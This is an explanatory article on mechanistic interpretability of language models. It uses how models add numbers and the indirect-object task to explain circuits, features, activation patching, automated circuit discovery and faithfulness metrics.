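# Identifying the internal computation behind a language model's answer

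## What does it mean to ask which computation produced an answer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from a particular input to a particular output. Much of it concerns language models, which are networks that continue a given text. Developers choose a model's design and training procedure, but they don't specify the steps it uses to reach an answer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until it continues text well. Researchers then have to reconstruct the steps, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program.

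In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59, and it answered 95. Their look at its internals suggested that it had roughly estimated the total while separately computing the exact last digit. Anthropic's plain-language companion to the study, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes two other ways the model might have reached the answer. It might have memorised the sum in training, or it might have used the longhand method taught in school. However, when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had used the longhand method, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

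Each of these accounts leads to the answer 95, so we can't choose between them from the answer alone. We need to know what there is inside the model to describe before we can say what evidence would distinguish them, or whether only one can be right.

### From the prompt to the next token

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, like most language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. It first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of a running total, kept separately for each token's position, that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every later part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel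 because it does no processing of its own and the parts can affect one another only through it.

The parts come in layers, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Write $x$ for the whole stream, with one vector $x_i$ for each position $i$. Leaving out some normalisation and constant terms, one layer does this:

$$x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Each $h$ is an attention head, a component that moves information from one position to another. Its output at position $i$ is

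$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{i,j}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ sets how much position $i$ receives from position $j$, $W_V$ selects what information is sent, and $W_O$ sets the form in which it is received. The matrices are fixed by training, but the network recomputes the weights $A$ for every input. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block passes the vector at each position separately through many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token, and a token with a high score becomes the output. The whole computation from input to scores is called a forward pass. A longer answer takes one pass per token, with each new token added to the input for the next pass. Any number or list of numbers that the network computes during a pass is called an activation.

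For the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Lindsey and colleagues also used, the model computes its scores for the next token at the position of the equals sign. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers would have to predict the next token from the present one alone, so at this position it could only predict whatever tends to follow an equals sign. For the model to answer 95, attention heads have to bring information about 36 and 59 to that position, and the network then has to turn that information into a high score for the right number.

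Anyone who has a language model's weights can run it and record every activation. But Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that such a record explains very little. They observe that one could write the entire model as a single mathematical function and still have no explanation of why it behaves as it does in a particular case. Researchers want a description that is less detailed than the complete arithmetic but more detailed than "the model added two numbers."

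The grain of a description is how finely it divides the computation, from single numbers to the task as a whole. Four terms recur in descriptions of intermediate grain and in tests of those descriptions. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. A feature is a property of the input, such as the second number ending in 9, that the network is said to represent, usually as a direction in its activations. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure from input to output that can be stated without mentioning the network, such as longhand addition. An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an internal activation to see what happens to the output.

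### One run, many types

The forward pass that gave 95 was a run, meaning one occasion on which the model processed an input. Sending the same prompt again would produce a second run. How reliable was the first run?

As it stands, the question has no answer, because a single run of a process has no success rate. Philosophers worked this out while thinking about human beliefs. *How to Think about Reliability* (Alston, 1995) observes that a particular belief-forming process "occurs just once", and the belief it produces is either true or false. Only a process type, meaning a repeatable kind of process that can have many runs, can have a success rate. Alston adds that this rate is how the process would perform over a suitable range of cases, rather than how it has performed so far. A new thermometer may therefore be reliable before anyone has used it. On this view, a model's way of adding could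 be reliable or unreliable even if 36+59 were the only sum anyone ever gave it.

Every run of a process belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process that produced her belief is a visual process, a process of judging trees by their leaves, and, because window glass is solid, a process of identifying trees behind solid obstructions. These types differ widely in how often they lead to true beliefs.

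The same is true of the sum 36+59. It is one of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, all of which Lindsey and colleagues used to map what individual features respond to. It is also one of the 4,500 sums in which the last digits add up to ten or more, so that longhand addition needs a carry, and one of the 200 in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Suppose a model gets every sum without a carry right, and 3,600 of the 4,500 with a carry, including all 200 in the last group. Its success rate is then 91 per cent on all the sums, 80 per cent on sums with a carry, and 100 per cent on sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. All three figures are correct, and the run on 36+59 belongs to all three types. It also belongs to less relevant types, such as runs that take place on a Wednesday and runs that end in a right answer. Runs of the second kind are always successful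 by definition, so their success rate doesn't help anyone decide whether to rely on the model. Conee and Feldman call the puzzle of saying which type counts the generality problem.

People who measure language models for practical purposes also have to choose a type, even if they don't call it that. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability over a sequence of independent tasks and relative to a stated definition of failure, not as a property of the model alone. It also distinguishes general-purpose reliability from reliability within a single domain.

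All the serious candidates so far group runs by the question the model was given. Runs can also be grouped by what happens inside the model, and the groups are then different. For example, Lindsey and colleagues connect one feature with adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That feature was also active while the model was completing the year in a journal citation, although the prompt didn't ask for addition. The citation and the sum have little in common as questions, but they may share a good part of their process. A description of that process could also include more than the forward pass. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) lists training data, human feedback, document retrieval, tools and the prompt among the possible additions.

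### Parts, computation and trust

"Which computation produced the answer?" can be a request for any of three things, and people often slide from one to another.

The question can be about which parts of the network were involved. A good answer names heads, MLP blocks or features that affected the output. Finding information about the sum in an activation is not enough, because the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

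The question can also be about what those parts computed. Someone could have a complete list of the heads and MLP blocks that mattered for the answer 95 without knowing whether together they carried a 1 or estimated a total. The model's success doesn't reveal this either, because many different algorithms can usually perform the same task, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes.

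The question can also be whether this way of computing deserves trust, meaning whether it gives right answers in the cases that matter to the person asking. An exact description of the method doesn't settle this, since a bad method can be described just as exactly. *Beyond transparency* (2025) draws a related distinction for algorithms in general, between getting correct results and executing the steps properly.

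The question of trust depends on the other two. Testing a model on many sums and counting the right answers gives a success rate only for the type of sum in the test, and the user will want to rely on the model for other types. Suppose two models both answer 89 when asked for 36+53, but one adds longhand while the other adds each column and drops any carry from the ones column. Both are right because this sum has nothing to carry, and they would agree on any test without such carries. Over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, however, the first model is always right and the second is right 5,500 times. Someone who knew each model's method could have predicted these results without asking either model another question.

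Real cases are messier but show the same gap. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest, had leaked into the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4, and that the model did much worse on contest problems that had not leaked. Its correct programs for the leaked problems were good evidence that it could recall solutions, but not that it could solve new problems. Anthropic relies on a similar connection when it presents insight into a model's mechanisms as a way to check whether the model deserves trust.

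Some philosophers make the dependence stricter. Alston defines the relevant type by the function operating on that occasion, meaning the particular way of going from features of the input to the content of the belief. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, defines it by the complete algorithm and the values of any variables that systematically affect how it runs. Applied to language models, either proposal would mean that we have to know what the model computed before we can say how reliable the run behind 95 was. Interpretability researchers ordinarily support a claim about what a model computed by pointing to the parts that do the computing. A judgment about whether to trust the answer would then depend on a description of the computation, which would in turn depend on identifying those parts.

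This works well enough if only one description fits. If several fit, it matters how they differ. Some differences are harmless. Elhage and colleagues show that one can stack the results of a layer's heads and multiply them by one large matrix, or multiply each head's result by its own smaller matrix and add the products. The two procedures give the same output for every possible input, so no success rate could depend on which one a researcher writes down. Differences in level of detail are harder to dismiss. "It added two numbers" and "it combined a rough total with an exact last digit" may both be true of the same run, but they place it in types that may succeed at different rates. The worst case is a pair of descriptions that contradict each other about what the model computed but pass every test researchers have run, because they can lead to different predictions about the next sum.

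Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in the research at hand. If they are right, "the function that was operating" may not refer to a single function, and an account of reliability like Alston's would lack a definite starting point.

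## At how many levels can one answer be described?

The most detailed description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 to 36+59 is the matrix arithmetic it performed, and the least detailed is that it added two numbers. Between these, one can describe the run by the attention heads and MLP blocks that took part, by features such as "the second number ends in 9", or by an algorithm.

These five descriptions don't form a strict hierarchy. For example, features aren't simply groups of components, since a feature can draw on neurons in several layers and one neuron can contribute to several features. Researchers agree on the descriptions at the two ends, because they can write out the model's arithmetic from its weights and check its answer by doing the addition. They disagree about the descriptions in between.

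### Three accounts of how models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models add by a general procedure or by recalling sums from their training data. They studied four open models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They first looked for the components that affected the answer by swapping activations between runs on different problems. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks. When they held all other components at their average values, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. They call this figure the circuit's faithfulness.

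Then they looked at single neurons. About 200 in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for good performance, and most of these followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range, so it helped a little with 226−68. Others became active when, for example, the first number was even. Switching off every neuron that followed a given rule cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many small rules each slightly raise the score of the right answer. They sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into such rules, but the labels are loose. They gave a neuron a label if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule covers.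 They also chose the rules by looking for patterns that people can recognise, which they acknowledge is a source of bias.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well, along with Llama3.1-8B, and they did find an algorithm. They began with how a model represents a single number. In GPT-J, part of the activation for a number rises steadily as the number grows, and other parts repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They proposed that the activation for a number $a$ is a fixed linear transformation of this list:

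$$B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{with a cosine and a sine for each of } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each pair of cosine and sine defines a point that moves round a circle and returns to its start every $T$ numbers. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, so the researchers describe numbers as lying on a generalised helix.

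To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced its activation for the first number with the activation their formula assigns to a different number. If the formula captures what the model uses, the score for the new total should rise. At the best layer it rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation for the new number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms. They then traced the helices through the model. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the total, and later blocks turn this into a score for the answer. The procedure is called Clock, a name from earlier work on small networks, because the numbers add like movements of a clock hand.

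Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features as their units. They drew an attribution graph, a map of how these features influenced one another and the answer in a single run. In this graph, separate paths produce the rough estimate of the total and the exact last digit. A key step on each path works like an entry in a lookup table. On the last-digit path, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5".

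### The same sum by rotation and by two paths

In the rotation account, 36 and 59 each have an angle on every circle, and adding the two angles gives the angle for the total. Adding 1 to a number, for example, rotates it by 3.6 degrees on the circle of 100 and by 36 degrees on the circle of 10.

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the total | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The total is 95 or 195 |
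| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |

The steadily rising part of the helix rules out 195, which leaves 95. In exact arithmetic the three smaller circles are then redundant. They matter because activations are noisy. If an error of 4 degrees turned 342 into 338 on the circle of 100, the nearest whole number would be 94. On the circle of 2, however, 94 and 95 lie on opposite sides. One simple way to combine the circles is to give each candidate total $c$ the score

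$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{T} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(36+59-c)}{T}\right)$$

With all four circles exact, 95 scores 4.00 and 94 scores only 1.12. The next-highest scores are 3.81, for 85 and 105, which differ from 95 only on the circle of 100. When an idealised model of this kind made a mistake, it would therefore tend to be off by ten rather than by one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for accuracy, and their preliminary results indicate that GPT-J would do much worse with the steadily rising part alone.

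On the two-path account, the features in Haiku's rough path indicated a sum near 92, while those in the other path indicated a last digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer. The model never has to carry a 1, as it would in longhand addition.

The Anthropic team tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had worked out the last digit by adding 9 to itself. The tens digit stayed the same, which is good evidence that the paths are partly separate. But an estimate of 92 can't have been the only information about size, because 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92 than 98 is. The team's fuller diagram includes a path of intermediate precision. They also warned against reading too much into the exact digits, because suppressing the features for a number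 ending in 9 gave 91, when adding 6 to itself should have given a last digit of 2.

Both accounts concern small numbers, and a model may fail on longer sums in another way. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Wen and colleagues explain that errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one because noise can push an internal signal for the carry over the boundary between two digits. Knowing how a model solves 36+59 might therefore be a poor guide to how often it gets long sums right.

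### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that we need to describe an information-processing system at three levels to understand it. The first is the problem, meaning what the system computes and why. The second is the algorithm, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The third is the physical implementation. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. Its algorithm might be to add columns of decimal digits from right to left. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm, but the physical implementation is very different.

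The middle level suits the work on language models well. The helix is a claim about representation, and the Clock is a claim about the algorithm that works on that representation. The other two levels fit this work less well.

Unlike a cash register, GPT-J was not designed to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it correctly answered 8,050 (80.5 per cent) of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the function it computes differs from addition on the other 1,950. Calling that function addition means treating those 1,950 answers as mistakes, and the outputs alone don't show that they are. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar practice in linguistics, where researchers attribute many errors in speech to limits of memory or attention rather than to ignorance of the language. They report a concern that such explanations need independent evidence, since without it researchers could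 explain away any failure of a theory.

A description of the algorithm can supply that evidence. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 normally to get 14, then converts 14 into February in later layers. It does not rotate around a circle from August to February, even though the problem is addition on a cycle of twelve and the model's activations for the months lie on a circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a question about months into a run on an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted total in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly a hundred, and never gave a month.

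The same method shows where some mistakes come from. Llama-3.1-8B gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but for questions like this one, the interventions recovered the correct total (here, 30) in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Someone who knew only the problem and the answers could not have separated these two steps, although one may be much more reliable than the other.

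Marr's third level has a different problem: it is unclear where implementation starts. The model's neurons implement the rotation, but they are themselves software, implemented by matrix arithmetic that a chip carries out. "Implementation" is better understood as a relation between two neighbouring descriptions than as a fixed bottom level. Biologists are used to this. Millière and Buckner note that neuroscientists look for mechanisms at the level of molecules, neuron firing, memory and reasoning, and at several levels in between.

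Nor can researchers work out the algorithm without looking at the hardware. In GPT-J's simple kind of MLP block, a neuron's input from two numbers $a$ and $b$ is roughly a sum $p(a) + q(b)$ plus a constant, and the neuron becomes active when this input is high enough. Now suppose someone wants a neuron that detects totals of 5. It has to respond to 1+4 and to 2+3. But

$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

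so a neuron that responds to both of these sums must also respond to 1+3 or to 2+4, which have the wrong totals. No such neuron can recognise a total in one step. The learned features in Haiku's attribution graph are under the same constraint, and the Anthropic team sees the lookup features as the intermediate step that it makes necessary. The MLP blocks in the Llama models are different, because each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. This is a convenient operation for adding angles, given the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use this identity, but they couldn't isolate the step in which GPT-J does so.

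### Do the three accounts conflict?

One description refines another if it adds detail. Someone who knew the finer description could work out the coarser one, and both can be true of the same run. Two descriptions are rivals if they give incompatible answers to the same question at the same level of detail.

Longhand addition and the two-path account are competing explanations. Suppose a researcher could make Haiku treat 59 as ending in 0 when it works out the last digit, without changing anything it computes about the size of the numbers. If the model were using longhand, it would get 6 in the ones column, carry nothing, and get 8 in the tens column, so it would answer 86. If it were combining a last digit of 6 with an estimate near 92, it would answer 96.

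The rotation and two-path accounts are much closer to each other. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 100 together with the steadily rising part gives the size. If we keep these two results and ignore the angles, we get something close to the two-path account. The Anthropic team also connects the two, seeing its features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the rotation method. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the same split, with slowly repeating features for the approximate size of the answer and quickly repeating ones for properties such as whether it is even.

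The refinement isn't perfect, because some important features in Haiku, such as one for sums that begin with 9, have no natural description in terms of circles. The two accounts also differ on how a model gets the last digit. In a lookup table, "6 and 9 give 5" is a separate entry, while on a circle it is one case of a general rule. A faulty entry could spoil only the 200 sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, whereas a distorted circle would affect many pairs of digits. Predicting Haiku's reliability on new sums would therefore require knowing which of these it has. Since the lookup features come from Haiku and the rotation from other models, both accounts could be right about the models they describe.

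Two accounts can agree at one level of description and still conflict at a finer one. In the Fourier features paper, attention layers are mainly responsible for properties such as whether the answer is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead found that attention heads in GPT-J mainly carry information and that MLP blocks do the adding. According to *Close enough?*, the Fourier features paper examined a version of GPT-2-XL with extra training on arithmetic, alongside GPT-J and another model that the researchers only prompted. Different models may divide the computation differently, but that wouldn't explain a disagreement about GPT-J itself.

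The heuristics and rotation accounts appear to conflict most sharply, because Nikankin and colleagues denied that a single algorithm was at work in two of the models where Kantamneni and Tegmark found one. The two groups largely agree about the neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark also saw neurons in GPT-J that respond to the numbers in regular, repeating patterns. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values. The groups disagree about whether the neurons combine their results into a representation of the total that later layers use, or each mostly raises the scores of plausible answers on its own.

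The best evidence on this question so far comes from Feucht and colleagues, who identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, that the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. Individually, the 28 neurons look like heuristics. For example, one responds when an even and an odd number make an odd total. But they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group contribute to the same circle. If each neuron's contribution is drawn as an arrow, the arrows in a group add up to an arrow at the correct angle for the total. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons with period 2, the model shifted probability from the right answer to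 the numbers immediately above and below it, as expected if the circles with small periods prevent such errors.

So in this layer, the heuristics and the rotation are the same process described at two levels of detail. The experiments with months also make it hard to argue that the neurons only promote particular answers, because the model forms a total of 14 before reaching an answer that isn't a number. The result may not hold elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied one model, and with ordinary sums the two inputs seem to have partly merged before this layer, so some of the adding may happen earlier. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that the rotation account worked less well for Llama3.1-8B than for their other models, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together. A weaker version of Nikankin and colleagues' claim could therefore still be true,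 in which the model uses rotation for only part of the computation.

### Several mechanisms at once

Several mechanisms may also contribute to one answer, which is different from one mechanism having several descriptions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models run many kinds of mechanism in parallel, from recall of memorised text and shallow rules of thumb to compact circuits that capture a general principle. The sophisticated mechanisms don't replace the crude ones, and they think this matters for how far anyone should trust the models.

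Researchers can intervene on a model to test whether two descriptions refer to separate mechanisms or to the same one. When the Anthropic team suppressed the last-digit path in Haiku, the path for the size of the answer stayed mostly intact. These are two mechanisms, so a description of only one would be incomplete. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, switching off all the neurons that contribute to the circle of 10 would also remove the rotation on that circle. The neurons and the rotation are the same mechanism described at two levels, and either description could be complete at its own level.

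How parallel mechanisms affect reliability depends on how they combine. Suppose a model needs both a close enough estimate of the answer's size, which it gets on 95 per cent of sums, and the right last digit, which it gets on 98 per cent. It will then be right on at least 93 per cent of sums and at most 95. Suppose the model has also memorised some common sums, such as 50+50, and recall can supply the right answer when the calculation goes wrong. The model could then be more reliable than its calculation alone, but only on the sums it has memorised. For a run on 50+50, "recalled the answer" and "calculated the answer" might both be true, without either being a more detailed description of the other.

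## How do researchers find the parts of a network that matter for an answer?

Nikankin and colleagues located their arithmetic circuit with activation patching, in which they swapped activations between runs on different problems. Many claims that a particular head or MLP block contributed to an answer are based on this method or a faster approximation of it. Activation patching is easier to follow on a simpler task than addition.

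A competent language model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this the indirect-object task, and OpenAI's GPT-2 small does it well. They usually measure success by the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

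### Patching one activation

Activation patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the model gets the original prompt. In the corrupted run, it gets a prompt that is as similar as possible but lacks the information the task depends on. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" does this, because Mary and John are then about equally likely to get the drink. The researcher saves the activations from this run. In the patched run, the model gets the original prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last position, with its value from the corrupted run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual. Here is an example with invented numbers:

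| Run | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Clean, with one head's output from the corrupted run | 15.2 | 13.1 | 2.1 |

Patching this head removes 1.4 of the 3.5, or 40 per cent. So the head's output differs between the two prompts in a way that affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show what the head computes.

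Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a clean activation into the corrupted run to see how much of the logit difference comes back. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching a corrupted activation into the clean run as a test of whether a component is necessary, and the reverse as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the name on its own, corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one ruins the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

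### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This let them find the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads in seven groups. When the model reaches the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads provide the same information by another route, with help from previous-token heads. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last position, where they make three name-mover heads attend less to John. The name-mover heads attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads lower the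 score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues guess may help the model avoid confident mistakes. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice and output the one that is left.

The researchers did not expect to find the last group, the backup name-mover heads. When they knocked out all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because eight backup heads took over. Someone who measured only the effect of removing the name movers would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

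Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, it should do worse when both names are repeated. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. Their account also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task if they knock out all the MLP blocks after the first.

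### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components, counting each head's three kinds of input separately. Patching them one at a time takes a separate run for each edge on each prompt, and larger models have many more edges.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that does this pruning. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of the full model. If removing the edge increases this distance by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays out. They tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be higher than 17. It kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers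 had found by hand. Because ACDC removes edges one after another, their order can affect the result, as it did in one of the experiments.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiments with an estimate. Write $z$ for an edge's clean activation, $z'$ for its corrupted one and $m$ for the logit difference. The estimated effect of patching is

$$(z' - z) \cdot \nabla m$$

where $\nabla m$ is the slope of $m$ with respect to the receiving component's input in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge in the network. But the slope at one point can mislead. Suppose the logit difference is three times some activation until the activation reaches 1, and stays at 3 from then on. If the activation is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching would lower the logit difference from 3 to 0. The slope at 2 is zero, however, so EAP estimates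 no effect at all.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) presents a version called EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. In the invented example, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.2, so the estimated effect is −2.4, much closer to the true −3.

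Both versions still score each edge separately, whereas learned masks are trained on all the edges together. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), every edge has a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its clean activation gets through. Training adjusts these numbers to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Rounding them to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first uses EAP to discard unpromising edges, then trains masks on the rest. Discarding too many edges in the first step can remove the S-inhibition heads, which score weakly on their own but matter in combination.

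### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

These methods don't always return the same circuit, so researchers need a way to judge the results. The most common test is faithfulness, the figure that Nikankin and colleagues reported for their arithmetic circuit after overwriting everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

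$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit left intact, $m(N)$ is that of the full network, and $m(\varnothing)$ is what remains after overwriting everything. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means it recovers nothing. By a simpler measure, Wang and colleagues found that their circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But a cruder circuit without the backup and negative name-mover heads did about as well, because a faithfulness score can't show that backup heads are missing when the main heads are present.

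Completeness is meant to catch this. A circuit $C$ is complete if it still behaves like the full model $M$ when the researcher knocks out the same parts of both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. The crude circuit fails when $K$ is the set of name movers, because the full model still has backup name movers. Nobody can check every subset, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. For the fuller circuit, Wang and colleagues found small gaps with random subsets and with whole groups of heads. However, the circuit failed the strictest version of the test, a search for the worst case, which found a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

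Completeness does not exclude idle parts, since the entire network is perfectly faithful and perfectly complete. Minimality excludes them by requiring every part of the circuit to make a difference, at least once some other parts have been removed. Every head in the indirect-object circuit passed this test, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the logit difference. A circuit missing half its parts could also pass.

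Mueller and colleagues used faithfulness to compare the search methods on language, arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks. To avoid favouring one circuit size, they measured each method over many sizes:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit the method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, and 0 is a perfect score. EAP-IG did best on average. It scored between 0.00 and 0.22 on eleven combinations of model and task, while random circuits scored around 0.7. Exact patching, which EAP-IG only approximates, scored 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in another model, Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because exact patching is slow, and that the effects of removing edges singly may not predict the effect of removing many.

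The ranking doesn't show which method is best at finding small circuits that people could understand. Half of the integral's range covers circuits that keep more than half the edges, and only a hundredth covers circuits that keep fewer than 1 per cent. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. The version of EAP-IG that scored best on faithfulness scored 0.71 on this test. Plain EAP with average activations scored 0.78, although its circuits for GPT-2 small were much less faithful. The models are different, but this is some evidence that a method can be better at preserving the output without being better at finding the true circuit.

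Newer papers use the same benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that another gradient method, RelP, works well for edges in Llama 3.1. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that learns its scores and extends the benchmark to single neurons and learned features.

### The analyst's choices

A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher runs the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied the method. Here are the main choices, with what happened to the score:

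| Choice | Some options | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | The right name comes first or second | Higher when it comes second |
| Corruption | How many corrupted prompts to average over | Higher with more prompts |
| Ablation (what replaces an activation) | Zero, an average, or the value from one corrupted prompt | Lower with single values than with averages |
| Metric | Average the logit differences or the percentages | Higher with percentages |
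| Nodes or edges | Overwrite whole components or single connections | Higher with edges |
| Positions | Only those outside the circuit, or all | Lower with all |

A researcher searching for a new circuit also has to choose the threshold for including an edge. Wang and colleagues' score of 87 per cent came from one combination of these settings, and other reasonable combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

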